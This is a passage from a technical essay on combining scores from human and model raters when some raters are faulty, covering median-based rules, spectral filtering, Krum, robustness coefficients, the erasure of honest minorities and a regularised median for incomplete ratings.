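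Their guarantee for the geometric median is also weak for three raters. The error bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−nβ²/2), where n is the number of raters and β is a safety margin that must be smaller than 1/2 − α. For n = 3, the guaranteed probability never exceeds 31%. With β = 0.2, reaching 95% takes 150 raters. Minsker's guarantee involves no probability and is more useful here. If one of three raters is faulty and the other two are within r of the correct scores, the geometric median is within 1.15r of those scores.

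### Raters that make the same mistakes

The figure of 150 raters and the chances of two faults out of three both assume that models fail independently. Models that learned from similar data often err together, and averaging them then reduces error only as much as averaging a smaller number of independent raters would. If each rater's error has the same variance and every pair of errors has correlation γ, the variance of the mean is (1 + (n − 1)γ)/n times that of one rater. The *effective panel size* is therefore n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), which approaches 1/γ as n grows but never exceeds it.

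On HelpSteer2, the average correlation between two models' scores was 0.49. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and all 13 are equivalent to 1.9. On UltraFeedback, the correlation was 0.71, so three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones and 13 to 1.4. In the experiments, the error fell sharply as panels grew from one model to three and then levelled off.

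These correlations probably overstate the problem. The formula needs the correlation between errors, but the study measured the correlation between scores, which is also high when two models both recognise good answers. Two perfect raters would have a correlation of 1 and no errors. A second measurement, of how often two models score close to the reference on the same answers, is nearer to what the formula needs. It gave correlations between 0.45 and 0.53, which again makes three models equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, though a mistaken reference score would also make good models appear to be wrong together.

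The effective size describes ordinary error in the mean. For the geometric median, the more serious danger is that two of the three models fail on the same answer. Suppose each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, at least two fail together on 2.8% of answers. If all three work or fail together in half of all cases, and independently in the rest, the figure rises to 6.4%. The study did not test this, because it injected faults into each report separately. But the models on a panel share the same instructions and the same program for reading replies, and one awkward question could cause several of them to fail at once.

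No combination rule can correct a bias that most of the panel shares. On UltraFeedback, 12 of the 13 models scored honesty higher than the GPT-4 reference did, 11 of them by at least 0.33 points on average. A panel of three drawn from those 11 will usually score honesty higher than GPT-4 does, whether the combiner uses the mean, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

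## How error grows with the number of values, and how removing outliers limits it

The guaranteed limit on the geometric median's error tends to grow with the number of values. Statisticians have worked out how fast the error grows, assuming there is one right vector that honest raters report with random errors. This assumption suits attribute scores better than people's priorities, because honest people can disagree about what matters without anyone being mistaken.

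### Huber's contamination model

In Peter Huber's 1964 model, each report comes from the honest noise distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε. In the simplest version, an honest rater's error on each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently of the errors on other values.

In Huber's model, faulty raters choose their distribution without seeing the honest reports. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use a stronger version in which an adversary inspects all n reports and replaces up to εn of them. The bigger difference from the Byzantine model is that honest raters' reports must now cluster around one point in a known pattern.

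If no raters are faulty, the mean's error is about σ√(d/n), which shrinks as more raters report. If some are faulty, some error remains however many raters report. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) explain why in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*. For ε = 0.1, two bell curves for a single value with centres 0.28σ apart overlap so much that adding 10% of well-chosen faulty reports to either one produces the same overall distribution. The combiner can't determine from the reports which centre is right, so its error is at least 0.14σ in one of the two cases.

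For a single value, the median achieves this limit. If all the faulty reports are too high, the half of reports below the median are all honest, and they make up 55.6% of the honest reports. If the honest reports follow a bell curve, the median is then 0.14σ above its centre.

### A small bias on every value

Suppose there are d values and every faulty rater reports each one σ too high. An error of this size looks ordinary on any one value, since about one honest report in six is at least that high. The whole report is σ√d from the right vector, which is also the typical distance of an honest report. Checking whether each value is within the normal range, or how far each report is from the centre, would therefore not expose the fault.

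The coordinate-wise median is then 0.14σ too high on every value. Straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so the total error over d values is 0.14σ√d.

The geometric median has a similar problem. The faulty raters all pull in the same direction, while the honest reports surround the right vector, so their pulls mostly cancel. If the result moves a distance t, each honest rater pulls it back with an average force of only about t/(σ√d), because most of the pull is sideways. The forces balance when t is about σ√d × ε/(1 − ε), which matches the floor Acharya and colleagues found in simulations.

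The table gives the errors for ε = 0.1 and an unlimited number of raters. The errors for the geometric median come from the exact balance of forces and are slightly higher than those from the formula.

| Rule | Error with 4 values | Error with 100 values |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.20σ | 1.00σ |
| Geometric median | 0.24σ | 1.12σ |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.28σ | 1.40σ |

The mean does best here only because the faulty reports stay close to the honest ones.

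Ordinary noise also grows with √d, so the geometric median's error floor hardly matters for small panels. With fewer than about 80 raters at ε = 0.1, the noise in a mean, σ√(d/n), exceeds this floor regardless of the number of values. Acharya and colleagues' panels had only three models and at most five attributes, so noise was the larger problem.

The geometric median can be wrong even about a value on which every honest rater agrees. In a proof by Lai and colleagues, honest reports vary on all the values except one, and the faulty raters pull the geometric median away from the agreed number on that one. With 100 values and ε = 0.1, the geometric median is off by about 1.1σ on that value, while the coordinate-wise median would get it exactly right.

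The √d factor matters less when the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, because the variances of all the values then add up to less than one. If the variances are equal, σ is below 1/√d, so an error of εσ√d is below ε. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, make a similar point about ordinary noise, which stays manageable with many values if the total variance is bounded. The factor matters more when each value has its own scale, such as scores from 0 to 4, because every extra value then adds noise.

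### The Tukey median

The *Tukey median*, or half-space median, avoids the √d factor. It is the point with the greatest depth. A point's depth is the smallest share of reports on either side of any flat cut through it, counting reports on the cut itself. When each report has only one value, the Tukey median is the ordinary median.

A short argument for ε = 0.1 shows why the number of values doesn't affect its error when there are enough raters:

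1. Every cut through the right vector leaves half the honest reports on each side. Its depth is therefore at least half of 90%, or 45%, and the Tukey median is at least as deep.
2. Suppose the Tukey median is a distance t from the right vector. Draw a cut through it at right angles to the line between the two. At least 45% of all reports must lie on the far side.
3. At most 10% of all reports are faulty, so at least 35% are honest reports on the far side. That is 38.9% of the honest reports, which is possible on a bell curve only if t is at most 0.28σ.

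This limit is no better than the coordinate-wise median's error in the table when there are four values, but it is five times smaller when there are 100. The Tukey median controls the error along every direction, including the one from the right vector to the result, whereas the coordinate-wise median controls it along only d directions, and small errors along all of them can add up.

Chen, Gao and Ren proved in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) that, with a finite number of raters, the squared error in units of σ² is of order d/n or ε², whichever is larger. No rule can achieve a smaller order. The theorem requires ε to be below 1/5 and d to be small compared with n, as *Improved performance guarantees for Tukey's median* (2024) notes.

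The Tukey median is hard to compute because there are infinitely many cuts to consider. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of values grows. Timothy Chan's 2004 exact algorithm takes on the order of n^(d − 1) steps for n raters and d values. With 1,000 raters, that is about a billion steps for four values and 10²⁷ for ten. In 1997, Huber complained that the robust methods then available could not handle even a regression on a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

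### Spectral filtering

Two teams published fast methods in 2016 that avoid most or all of the √d factor: Lai and colleagues, and Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*).

Neither method has to find every faulty report, because faulty reports that err in random directions largely cancel out. To move the mean far, many of them must err in the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction. As Diakonikolas and Kane explain, if a share ε of the reports moves the mean by a distance δ, those reports must be off by about δ/ε on average, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance.

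In the example with 100 values, each value has a variance of 0.99σ², so nothing looks wrong when the combiner checks one value at a time. But the faulty reports are 10σ from the right vector in the direction in which all 100 values rise together. This raises the variance in that direction to 9.9σ², compared with σ² for honest reports alone.

*Spectral filtering* searches for such directions:

1. Compute the mean of the reports and their *covariance matrix*, a table of how much each value varies and how each pair of values varies together.
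2. Find the direction in which the reports vary most. This is the matrix's top eigenvector, which standard software computes quickly.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest noise would produce, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each report lies from the centre in that direction. Remove the reports that are further out than noise can explain, or give them less weight.
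5. Return to step 1 with the remaining reports.

In the example, honest reports are rarely more than 4σ out in the suspicious direction, so one pass can remove all the faulty reports and almost no honest ones. With four values, the faulty reports are only 2σ out and the variance is 1.26σ². The version that Anderson and Phillips describe removes reports only when the variance exceeds (1 + 3ε log(1/ε))σ², which is 1.69σ² for ε = 0.1. It would therefore keep the faulty reports and return the plain mean, with an error of only 0.20σ.

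The filter also removes some honest reports. Diakonikolas and Kane show that, for bell-curve noise and a small enough ε, it can be designed so that more than two thirds of the reports it removes are faulty. Each pass then leaves a smaller share of faulty reports.

Lai and colleagues first reduce the weight of distant reports, then split the directions in the space into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. Faulty reports can't have moved the mean far in the low-variance half, so the method uses the mean there. It repeats the procedure on the high-variance half until one direction is left, and takes the median in that direction. The method took a couple of seconds on a laptop to combine 5,000 reports of 500 values each.

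### Error, assumptions and number of raters

The guarantees depend on what information the combiner has about the noise in honest raters' values. The table omits constant factors and factors logarithmic in the number of raters.

| Method | Assumption about honest noise | Error | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Known covariance, and extreme errors about as rare as on a bell curve | σε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
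| Filtering | Variance of at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | d/ε |
| Lai and colleagues' method | Bell curve with the same variance in every direction | σε√log d | d/ε² |

Filtering's error doesn't depend on the number of values, d, in either case. The error of Lai and colleagues' method grows only with √log d, which is about 2.1 for 100 values, while √d is 10.

At ε = 0.1, the first row implies about 1,000 raters for ten values and 10,000 for 100 values. These figures are rough because they leave out constant factors. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues tested filtering in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) with ten times as many reports, from 100,000 for 100 values to 400,000 for 400. With 10% of the reports faulty, the filter's error was almost the same as the error from averaging only the honest reports, while the geometric median's error kept growing with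 the number of values. The test shows that filtering works when data are plentiful and the noise follows the assumed bell curve.

The requirement that the covariance be known is hard to meet. If answers that score high on helpfulness also tend to score high on correctness, raters' errors on the two attributes may also rise and fall together. Honest reports then vary more in the direction where both scores increase, and a filter that assumes equal variance in every direction would remove some of them. Estimating the covariance from the contaminated reports takes about d²/ε² reports, or 10,000 for ten values at ε = 0.1.

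A filter can also wrongly remove a small group of honest raters. When Diakonikolas and colleagues added false data to the genetic records of 1,387 Europeans, their filter removed most of the false records but also some real ones, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey.

### Panels of five and surveys of thousands

Filtering helps little with a panel of five raters. If one of the five is faulty, ε = 0.2, and with five attributes d/ε² is 125 raters, far more than the panel has. Five honest raters scoring five attributes will typically, by chance, have a variance of about 2σ² or more in some direction, which is above the filter's threshold of 1.97σ² for ε = 0.2. The filter would therefore often discard an honest rater when nobody was faulty. With 5,000 honest raters, the largest variance in any direction would be only about 1.05σ².

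Anderson and Phillips partly overcome this problem by raising the threshold by a term that depends on √(d/n). With this change, several methods did roughly as well as the mean of the honest reports when the covariance was known and the noise followed a bell curve, even when there were few reports relative to the number of values. A panel of five would have to estimate its covariance from other data, such as the same raters' scores on earlier answers. The higher threshold would also remove only large outliers, and a median already protects against those.

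Filtering may suit a survey in which thousands of people score the same thing on many attributes. The Moral Machine data has 1.3 million raters, well above the about 2,300 needed for 23 weights at ε = 0.1. But these raters may not share a single right vector, in which case the variation between them is not just noise.

### Why √d and (d + 1)f + 1 are different limits

Under certain rules, the error can include a factor of √d, which a better rule can remove. Guaranteeing a result in the honest raters' convex hull is possible if and only if n ≥ (d + 1)f + 1.

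With 100 values, convex validity requires the faulty share of raters to be below 1/101, so it is impossible when 10% are faulty, however many raters there are. With enough raters, the Tukey median is still within 0.28σ of the right vector. Both results hold because they assume different things about honest raters. The impossibility proof places the reports in 101 separate clusters, any one of which might be entirely faulty. The 0.28σ guarantee assumes that honest reports follow a single bell curve, so they can't form such clusters. If the honest raters hold 101 different views, the guarantee no longer applies.

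Having enough raters for convex validity doesn't guarantee a small error, and the right vector may lie outside the convex hull of the honest raters' vectors. If 20 honest raters score ten values with independent bell-curve errors, this happens half the time, by a theorem J. G. Wendel proved in 1962. A combiner who wants to respect every unanimous comparison still has a reason to insist on convex validity, but one who wants the most accurate scores does not.

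## Telling faulty raters from honest minorities

A filter that removes outlying reports can remove honest ones too, as it did with some of the real genetic records from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Several simpler rules also judge each rater by how far their report is from everyone else's. These rules don't assume that honest reports follow a bell curve, but they can also exclude honest raters, because an honest rater with unusual values can send exactly the same report as a faulty one.

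### Rules based on distance

Blanchard and colleagues proposed *Krum*, which returns the one report with the closest neighbours:

1. For each report, find the n − f nearest reports, counting the report itself.
2. Add up the squared distances to them. The sum is the report's score.
3. Return the report with the lowest score.

This is the version in *Fixing by Mixing*. The original uses one fewer neighbour, and its guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 raters, as *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) notes. A variant, *MultiKrum*, averages the m reports with the lowest scores. It equals Krum when m = 1 and the plain mean when m = n.

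*Minimum-diameter averaging* judges whole groups of reports:

1. Form every group of n − f reports.
2. Find each group's diameter, which is the largest distance between any two of its reports.
3. Return the average of the group with the smallest diameter.

Krum uses only the distance between each pair of reports, so 100 raters require 4,950 distances. Minimum-diameter averaging with f = 10 requires comparing about 17 trillion groups, so it is practical only for small panels.

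*Nearest-neighbour mixing* replaces each report with the average of the n − f reports nearest to it, counting the report itself. The combiner then applies another rule, such as the median, to the n mixed reports.

In the four-rater example, any two honest reports are 0.71 apart. A faulty report of (1, 0, 0) is 1.08 from both the second and third honest reports. Every group that includes the faulty rater also includes at least one of those two, so minimum-diameter averaging discards (1, 0, 0) and returns the honest average.

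The faulty rater does better by copying the first honest rater. All four groups then have a diameter of 0.71, and the rule may return (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), depending on how the combiner breaks ties. The faulty rater can't do more than force a tie, because any three of the four raters include at least two honest ones, who are 0.71 apart.

| Rule | Error if the fourth rater reports (1, 0, 0) | Error if the fourth rater copies the first |
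|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| MultiKrum with m = 3 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0 | 0 or 0.24 |
| Plain mean | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Krum has the largest error in both cases because it must return one person's report, and no honest rater holds the average view. The original version could return (1, 0, 0), because that report ties with the first honest report for the lowest score. Krum's guarantee also requires at least five raters, and there are only four here.

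Mixing helps the coordinate-wise median here. When the faulty rater reports (1, 0, 0), the median of the original reports is 0.25 from the honest average before rescaling. The median of the mixed reports is 0.14 or 0.18 away, depending on how the combiner chooses between equally near neighbours.

### The robustness coefficient κ

To compare such rules, *Fixing by Mixing* introduced a coefficient, κ. Let the honest variance be the average squared distance between the honest reports and the honest average. A rule has robustness coefficient κ if

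(distance from the result to the honest average)² ≤ κ × honest variance

for every possible set of reports and every choice of which n − f raters are honest. In the four-rater example, the honest variance is 1/6, so κ = 1 would allow an error of up to 0.41. Unlike the approximation ratio, κ compares the error only with the spread of the honest reports.

The 2023 paper proved these bounds:

| Rule | Upper bound on κ | With 100 raters, 10 of them faulty |
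|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.84 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.06 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.06 |
| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.75 |
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.125 |

The error is proportional to the square root of κ. For the trimmed mean, it is at most 0.92 times the typical distance between an honest report and the honest average, and for Krum it is at most 2.6 times that distance.

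Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, showed that some of these bounds were looser than researchers had believed. They defined κ as the smallest number for which the inequality always holds, so each rule has a single value. For 100 raters and f = 10, their results put Krum's κ between 1.20 and 6.56. They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum, which practitioners already preferred to Krum, is robust. With m = n − f, its κ is between 0.5 and 2.62.

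The lower figure for Krum comes from a nearly even split. If 49 raters report 1 and 51 report 0, Krum returns 0. But if the ten faulty raters are all among the 51, most honest raters reported 1, and the honest average is 0.54. MultiKrum avoids much of this error by averaging many reports. Its upper bound is loose when few raters are faulty. The bound approaches 1 as f approaches zero, even though at f = 0 the rule is the plain mean and has no error. When 10% of raters are faulty, the trimmed mean has a better proven bound than MultiKrum.

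*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) uses a related coefficient for organisations that exchange vectors with their neighbours in a network, without a central combiner. It applies the coefficient to the differences between neighbours' vectors and compares the error with the squared length of the honest differences instead of their variance. As in approximate agreement, errors can build up over repeated exchanges.

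### Why κ does not depend on the number of values

None of the bounds contains d. For rules that handle each value separately, a bound for one value extends to the whole vector because squared distances add across values.

Krum's proof uses only distances between whole reports:

1. The honest raters' average score is at most twice the sum of squared distances from the honest reports to their average. The selected report has the lowest score of all, so its score is within this limit too.
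2. At most f of the selected report's n − f nearest reports are faulty, so at least n − 2f are honest.
3. If the selected report were very far from the honest average, it would also be far from most of these honest neighbours, and its score would exceed the limit.

Extra values still add error because the honest variance is a sum over values. If honest reports have variance σ² on each of d values, the total variance is dσ² and the guaranteed error is σ√(κd). With 100 values and 10% of raters faulty, the trimmed mean's guaranteed error is 9.2σ. The factor of √d that spectral filtering removes is still present, but it comes from the variance instead of κ.

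### What nearest-neighbour mixing improves

The trimmed mean's κ approaches zero as the share of faulty raters falls. For Krum and the two medians, κ is at least 1/3 when even one rater may be faulty, because a single faulty rater can tip a nearly even split. Mixing corrects this because any two groups of n − f neighbours share at least n − 2f reports, so when f is small, the mixed reports of honest raters lie much closer together than the originals. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that using a rule with coefficient κ after mixing gives a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f).

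With 1,000 raters and f = 10, this lowers the bound for Krum from 6.06 to 0.57 and the bound for the geometric median from 4.08 to 0.41. But with 100 raters and f = 10, Krum's bound rises slightly, from 6.75 to 6.89. The benefit for these rules is therefore proven only when fewer than about 10% of raters are faulty.

The paper's experiments showed a benefit at a higher share. Seventeen machines, four of them faulty, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. The honest machines held very different data, and the faulty ones used five attacks. Without faults, accuracy was 98%. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the five attacks.

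| Rule | Alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

These figures are the highest accuracies reached at any point in training, so a developer who doesn't know when to stop could get lower accuracy. Mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81% under one attack, but it raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy from 64% to 97% under an attack where the faulty machines copied an honest one.

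### Why a robust rule must erase small minorities

Every rule has a κ of at least f/(n − 2f). Suppose n − f raters give a value a weight of 0 and the other f give it a weight of 1.

1. The f raters who report 1 may be the faulty ones. All the honest raters then report 0, so the honest variance is zero. Any finite κ times zero is zero, so the result must be 0.
2. The faulty raters may instead be among those who report 0. The honest raters then consist of n − 2f who report 0 and f who report 1. Their average is f/(n − f) and their variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)².
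3. The combiner receives the same reports in both cases, so the result is still 0. Dividing the squared error by the variance gives f/(n − 2f).

With 100 raters and f = 10, ten honest people in the second case give the value all their weight, so the honest average is 0.11. Every rule with a finite κ still returns 0. This error corresponds to κ = 0.125, the lowest κ any rule can achieve, so even a rule that achieves it would ignore this minority.

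As with the breakdown point, the limit is half the raters: if half or more may be faulty, no rule has a finite κ.

Strong validity already has the same consequence, since it requires the result to match the honest raters whenever they all agree. Even if the 90 raters differ slightly, the ten may still be faulty, so the result must be no further from the 90 raters' average than √κ times their spread.

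Under some rules, a minority with more than f members can keep some influence. In the following table, f = 10, the supporters give all their weight to a rare value, and the other raters give all of theirs to one other value.

| Supporters out of 100 | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | MultiKrum (m = 90), or mixing then coordinate-wise median | Krum or either median alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
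| 10 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 15% | 6.3% | 5.6% | 0% |
| 30 | 30% | 25% | 22.2% | 0% |

Several small minorities can lose their influence at once. Suppose 70 people support only honesty, and three groups of ten support kindness, freedom and fairness respectively. Any one of the small groups might be entirely faulty, so box validity requires a weight of zero for all three values, even though 30% of the people support one of them.

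For people with rare values, the combiner's choice of f therefore sets the smallest group that can count on any influence. A higher f protects the result from more faulty raters but also erases larger minorities, even if nobody is faulty. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) quantifies the harm from setting f too high. If a combiner allows for f faulty raters but the actual number is only a, κ is at least f/(n − a − f). With 100 raters, none of them faulty, setting f to 30 makes κ at least about 0.43, and an honest minority of 30 can lose all its weight. The paper also proves that some rules offer no guarantee if f is too low, so simply choosing a very small f can't protect minorities.

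The combiner could give up strong validity instead. In the case with 90 raters and ten supporters, the honest average could be anywhere from 0 to 0.11. Returning the midpoint, 0.056, halves the largest possible error but lets ten faulty raters give weight to a value that no honest rater supports. Whether that is worse than ignoring ten honest people depends on the decision. For something a few residents badly need, such as step-free access, the midpoint seems easier to defend.

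Cambus and colleagues give an example of the same difficulty in which one of six machines sends a very distant vector. That vector may be an attack, or it may come from an honest machine with unusual data. They chose not to try to remove faulty machines, because removal could reduce accuracy when data differ between machines and no machine is malicious.

### Removing inconsistent people

The data cleaning in HelpSteer2 removed some raters because they regularly disagreed with others. Another approach is to check whether raters agree with themselves. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied this to PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to AI systems from 0 to 100. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

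They measured each person's inconsistency within themes such as privacy and self-harm by dividing the variance of the person's scores in a theme by the variance within random sets of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores for privacy requests, for example, vary about as much as their scores for unrelated requests.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. The inconsistent raters' errors therefore don't simply cancel out, and removing those raters makes the panel stricter. In a simulation with five raters per request, using only the more consistent half changed the majority label on 17 requests compared with the full pool, while using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since two random panels of five will also disagree on borderline requests.

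The best evidence that inconsistency can be a fault comes from people who scored the same thing more than once. In another dataset, PRISM, one person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them, usually because the material was too bland to have an opinion about. In PluriHarms, one person gave a score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

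Other inconsistencies are harder to call faults. When an AI gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one person scored the answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Both scores could be sincere, because the answer might seem balanced or evasive. The researchers judged that in 14 of the 44 cases, including this one, people formed a preference while answering. They recommend asking better questions in such cases instead of excluding the person.

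The theme-based ratio is weaker evidence than repeated questions because it can penalise careful judgement. A rater who scores a mild privacy request low and a dangerous one high has a high variance within the theme, and so appears less consistent than someone who scores all privacy requests alike, even if that person ignored the details.

The scores also showed no clear division between good and bad raters. Inconsistency varied gradually, and traits such as age, education and politics barely predicted it. A filter that removes everyone above the median inconsistency always treats half the raters as faulty. If half of them were faulty under the Byzantine model, no rule could have a finite κ on the full panel. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve the AI systems trained on the scores. The 18.6% therefore measures how much the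 choice of filter matters, not whether the filtered labels are better.

### Evidence from outside the reports

Checking raters against their own earlier answers, rather than against each other, lets people with rare but stable values pass. The lower limit on κ assumes that the reports are the combiner's only information, so any independent evidence about who is honest can help.

Suppose 90 people give a value no weight, ten give it all their weight, and at most ten of the 100 are faulty. If an independent check confirms that four of the ten supporters are honest, the honest average must be between 4.3% and 11.1%, so zero is no longer a defensible result. Reliability scores based on agreement between raters don't provide such evidence, because they come from the same reports.

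Repeating questions is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that a 5% rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. But repeated questions can't identify a malicious rater who always gives the same false answer, or show when raters understand a question differently, for instance if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting.

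Group quotas protect minorities that the combiner can identify beforehand. The combiner gives each group a fixed share of the total weight, combines the reports within each group using a robust rule, and then averages the group results, weighted by share. If the ten supporters form a recognised group with 10% of the weight, their value keeps that weight, and a median within the group can tolerate four faulty members. Six faulty members who agree would control the group's median, but the quota limits their influence to 10% of the total. Someone must decide which groups get a quota, and must verify membership so that faulty raters can't all join the same small group. Bachmann and colleagues propose that the public set group weights, which would give the choice of groups some legitimacy.

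A small trusted sample can help even if the combiner can't identify the groups. Chen and colleagues mention training systems in which the central server keeps representative data to check what other machines send, although this may compromise privacy. For value vectors, the combiner could interview a random sample of people whose identity and answers it can verify. If 10% of the honest population supports a rare value, 29 interviews have a 95% chance of including at least one supporter. Finding one would show that the value has genuine support, but estimating its share accurately would take many more interviews.

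### Returning several candidate vectors

When honest raters may be a minority, the combiner can return a short list of vectors instead of one. Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant developed this approach, called *list-decodable learning*, in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2017). If a share α of the raters is honest, the aim is a list of roughly 1/α vectors, at least one of which is close to the honest average. The guarantee requires the honest reports to have a standard deviation of at most some σ in every direction, and the error is then of order σ/√α, ignoring logarithmic factors.

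The list can't be much shorter. Suppose 100 raters form four groups of 25, each group reports a different vector, and only one group is honest. Any of the groups might be the honest one, so the list must include all four vectors.

With α = 0.1, a list can keep a view held by ten of 100 raters, which every rule with a finite κ would erase at f = 10. The list may also include vectors from faulty raters, since the method doesn't determine which group is honest. If the honest raters hold several views, the list may contain each view but not a compromise between them.

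Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant also showed how to use a small trusted sample to select a vector from the list. The sample can be much smaller than one needed to determine the whole vector, because it only has to distinguish between a few candidates. For public priorities, a citizens' council could choose, and with α = 0.1 it would compare about ten vectors.

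## Incomplete reports, different scales and fake accounts

The rules so far combine complete lists from a known group of raters. On an open platform, where anyone can create an account, most lists are nearly empty. A video site, for example, has more videos than anyone can watch. Even in HelpSteer2, an answer might have only three raters. People also use scales differently, and one person may control several accounts. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) designed a rule for combining incomplete scores on different scales when some raters are faulty.

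Here, each rater's vector has one entry for each *item*, such as a video or a research paper, and the entry is blank if the rater hasn't scored that item.

### How a few raters can control an item

The median's guarantee holds only if most of the raters of each item are honest. If the only person to score an item is a faulty rater who gives it 1,000, the median is 1,000, even if the platform has a million honest raters. An attacker can therefore target items that few honest people have seen.

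Suppose 1,000 honest raters each score a random 1% of the items, so each item gets about ten honest scores. If fifteen faulty raters score every item, they are only 1.5% of all raters but give the majority of scores on most items. So a low share of faulty raters overall doesn't guarantee that they are a minority on any particular item.

### Limiting each rater's effect

Allouah and colleagues limit how much each rater can change the result, because faulty raters may outnumber honest ones on some items. A rule has *Lipschitz resilience* if removing any one rater's whole list changes each item's score by at most a fixed amount L. So f faulty raters can move a score by at most f × L from what it would be without them. This holds even if every rater of an item is faulty, and applying the rule doesn't require an estimate of f.

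Neither the mean nor the median has this property for any L. One rater can move the mean anywhere. For the median, suppose half of an item's raters give it 0 and the other half give it 100, so the median is 50. One more rater who gives 100 moves the median to 100. If we replace 100 with a larger number, the jump grows in proportion, so no fixed L works, however many raters there are. Allouah and colleagues note that the trimmed mean fails in a similar way.

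A range check that keeps all scores between 0 and 4 satisfies the property with L = 4, because no score can then change by more than 4. This guarantee is nearly worthless, since a single rater may still decide the result.

### The regularised median

Allouah and colleagues get Lipschitz resilience by adding one term to the ordinary median. If m raters give an item the scores x₁ to xₘ, its *quadratically regularised median* is the number z that minimises

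z²/(2L) + |z − x₁| + |z − x₂| + … + |z − xₘ|

Without the first term, this is the ordinary median. Each rater pulls the result towards their own score with one unit of force, as under the geometric median. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the result back towards zero with a force of z/L.

When L = 0.5, one rater who gives an item 10 raises its score from 0 to 0.5, where the spring balances the rater's pull. Three raters who give 10 raise it to 1.5, and it takes twenty to raise it to 10. Further raters who give 10 leave it there.

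The proof of resilience uses the same balance. Adding or removing a rater changes the total pull at any point by at most one unit. The spring's pull changes by one unit over a distance of L, so the point of balance can't move more than L.

The choice of L affects honest and faulty raters alike:

| L | Score if one rater gives 10 | Score if five raters give 10 | Raters needed to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
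| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 |

The drawback of this protection is that items with few ratings stay near zero, whatever their quality, because the rule cannot distinguish a few early admirers from a few faulty raters. With L = 0.5, an item to which three people give 10 scores 1.5, while an item to which four people give 2 scores 2. A new video that everyone admires can therefore rank below a mediocre one with slightly more ratings.

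Zero also has to be a sensible default for unrated items. On a scale from 0 to 4, it would give them the worst possible score, so the combiner might first subtract 2 from every reported score.

Items that people disagree about can also score near zero. Suppose 100 people give an item 0 and another 100 give it 10. Their pulls cancel at every point between 0 and 10, so with L = 0.5 the spring brings the score to 0, although the average is 5. Ten faulty raters who give 10 can then raise the score to 5, which is the largest shift the guarantee allows (f × L). In an appendix, Allouah and colleagues propose a separate measure of polarisation, which would distinguish a disputed item from one that nobody has scored.

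### Why rescaling each rater separately fails

Some reviewers of research papers rarely go beyond "weak accept" or "weak reject", while others often give definite verdicts. If everyone scored every item, the combiner could use *min-max rescaling*, which stretches each rater's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. When raters score different items, this can make their scores even harder to compare, because a rater's highest score may belong to a mediocre item.

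Suppose five items have true scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and all raters agree on them. Half the raters score only the first three items, and the other half score all except the third.

| True score | First group, rescaled | Second group, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | – |
| 3 | – | 0.75 |
| 4 | – | 1 |

The item worth 2 now scores higher than the item worth 3 and ties with the item worth 4. No rater is faulty, and adding more raters to each group would not change the result.

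*Sparse unanimity* is the requirement that a rule avoid such mistakes once there are enough raters. The rule must recover the true scores, up to a change of scale and a constant shift, whenever three conditions hold:

- All raters agree on the true scores, but each may multiply them by a positive number, add a constant and leave out some items.
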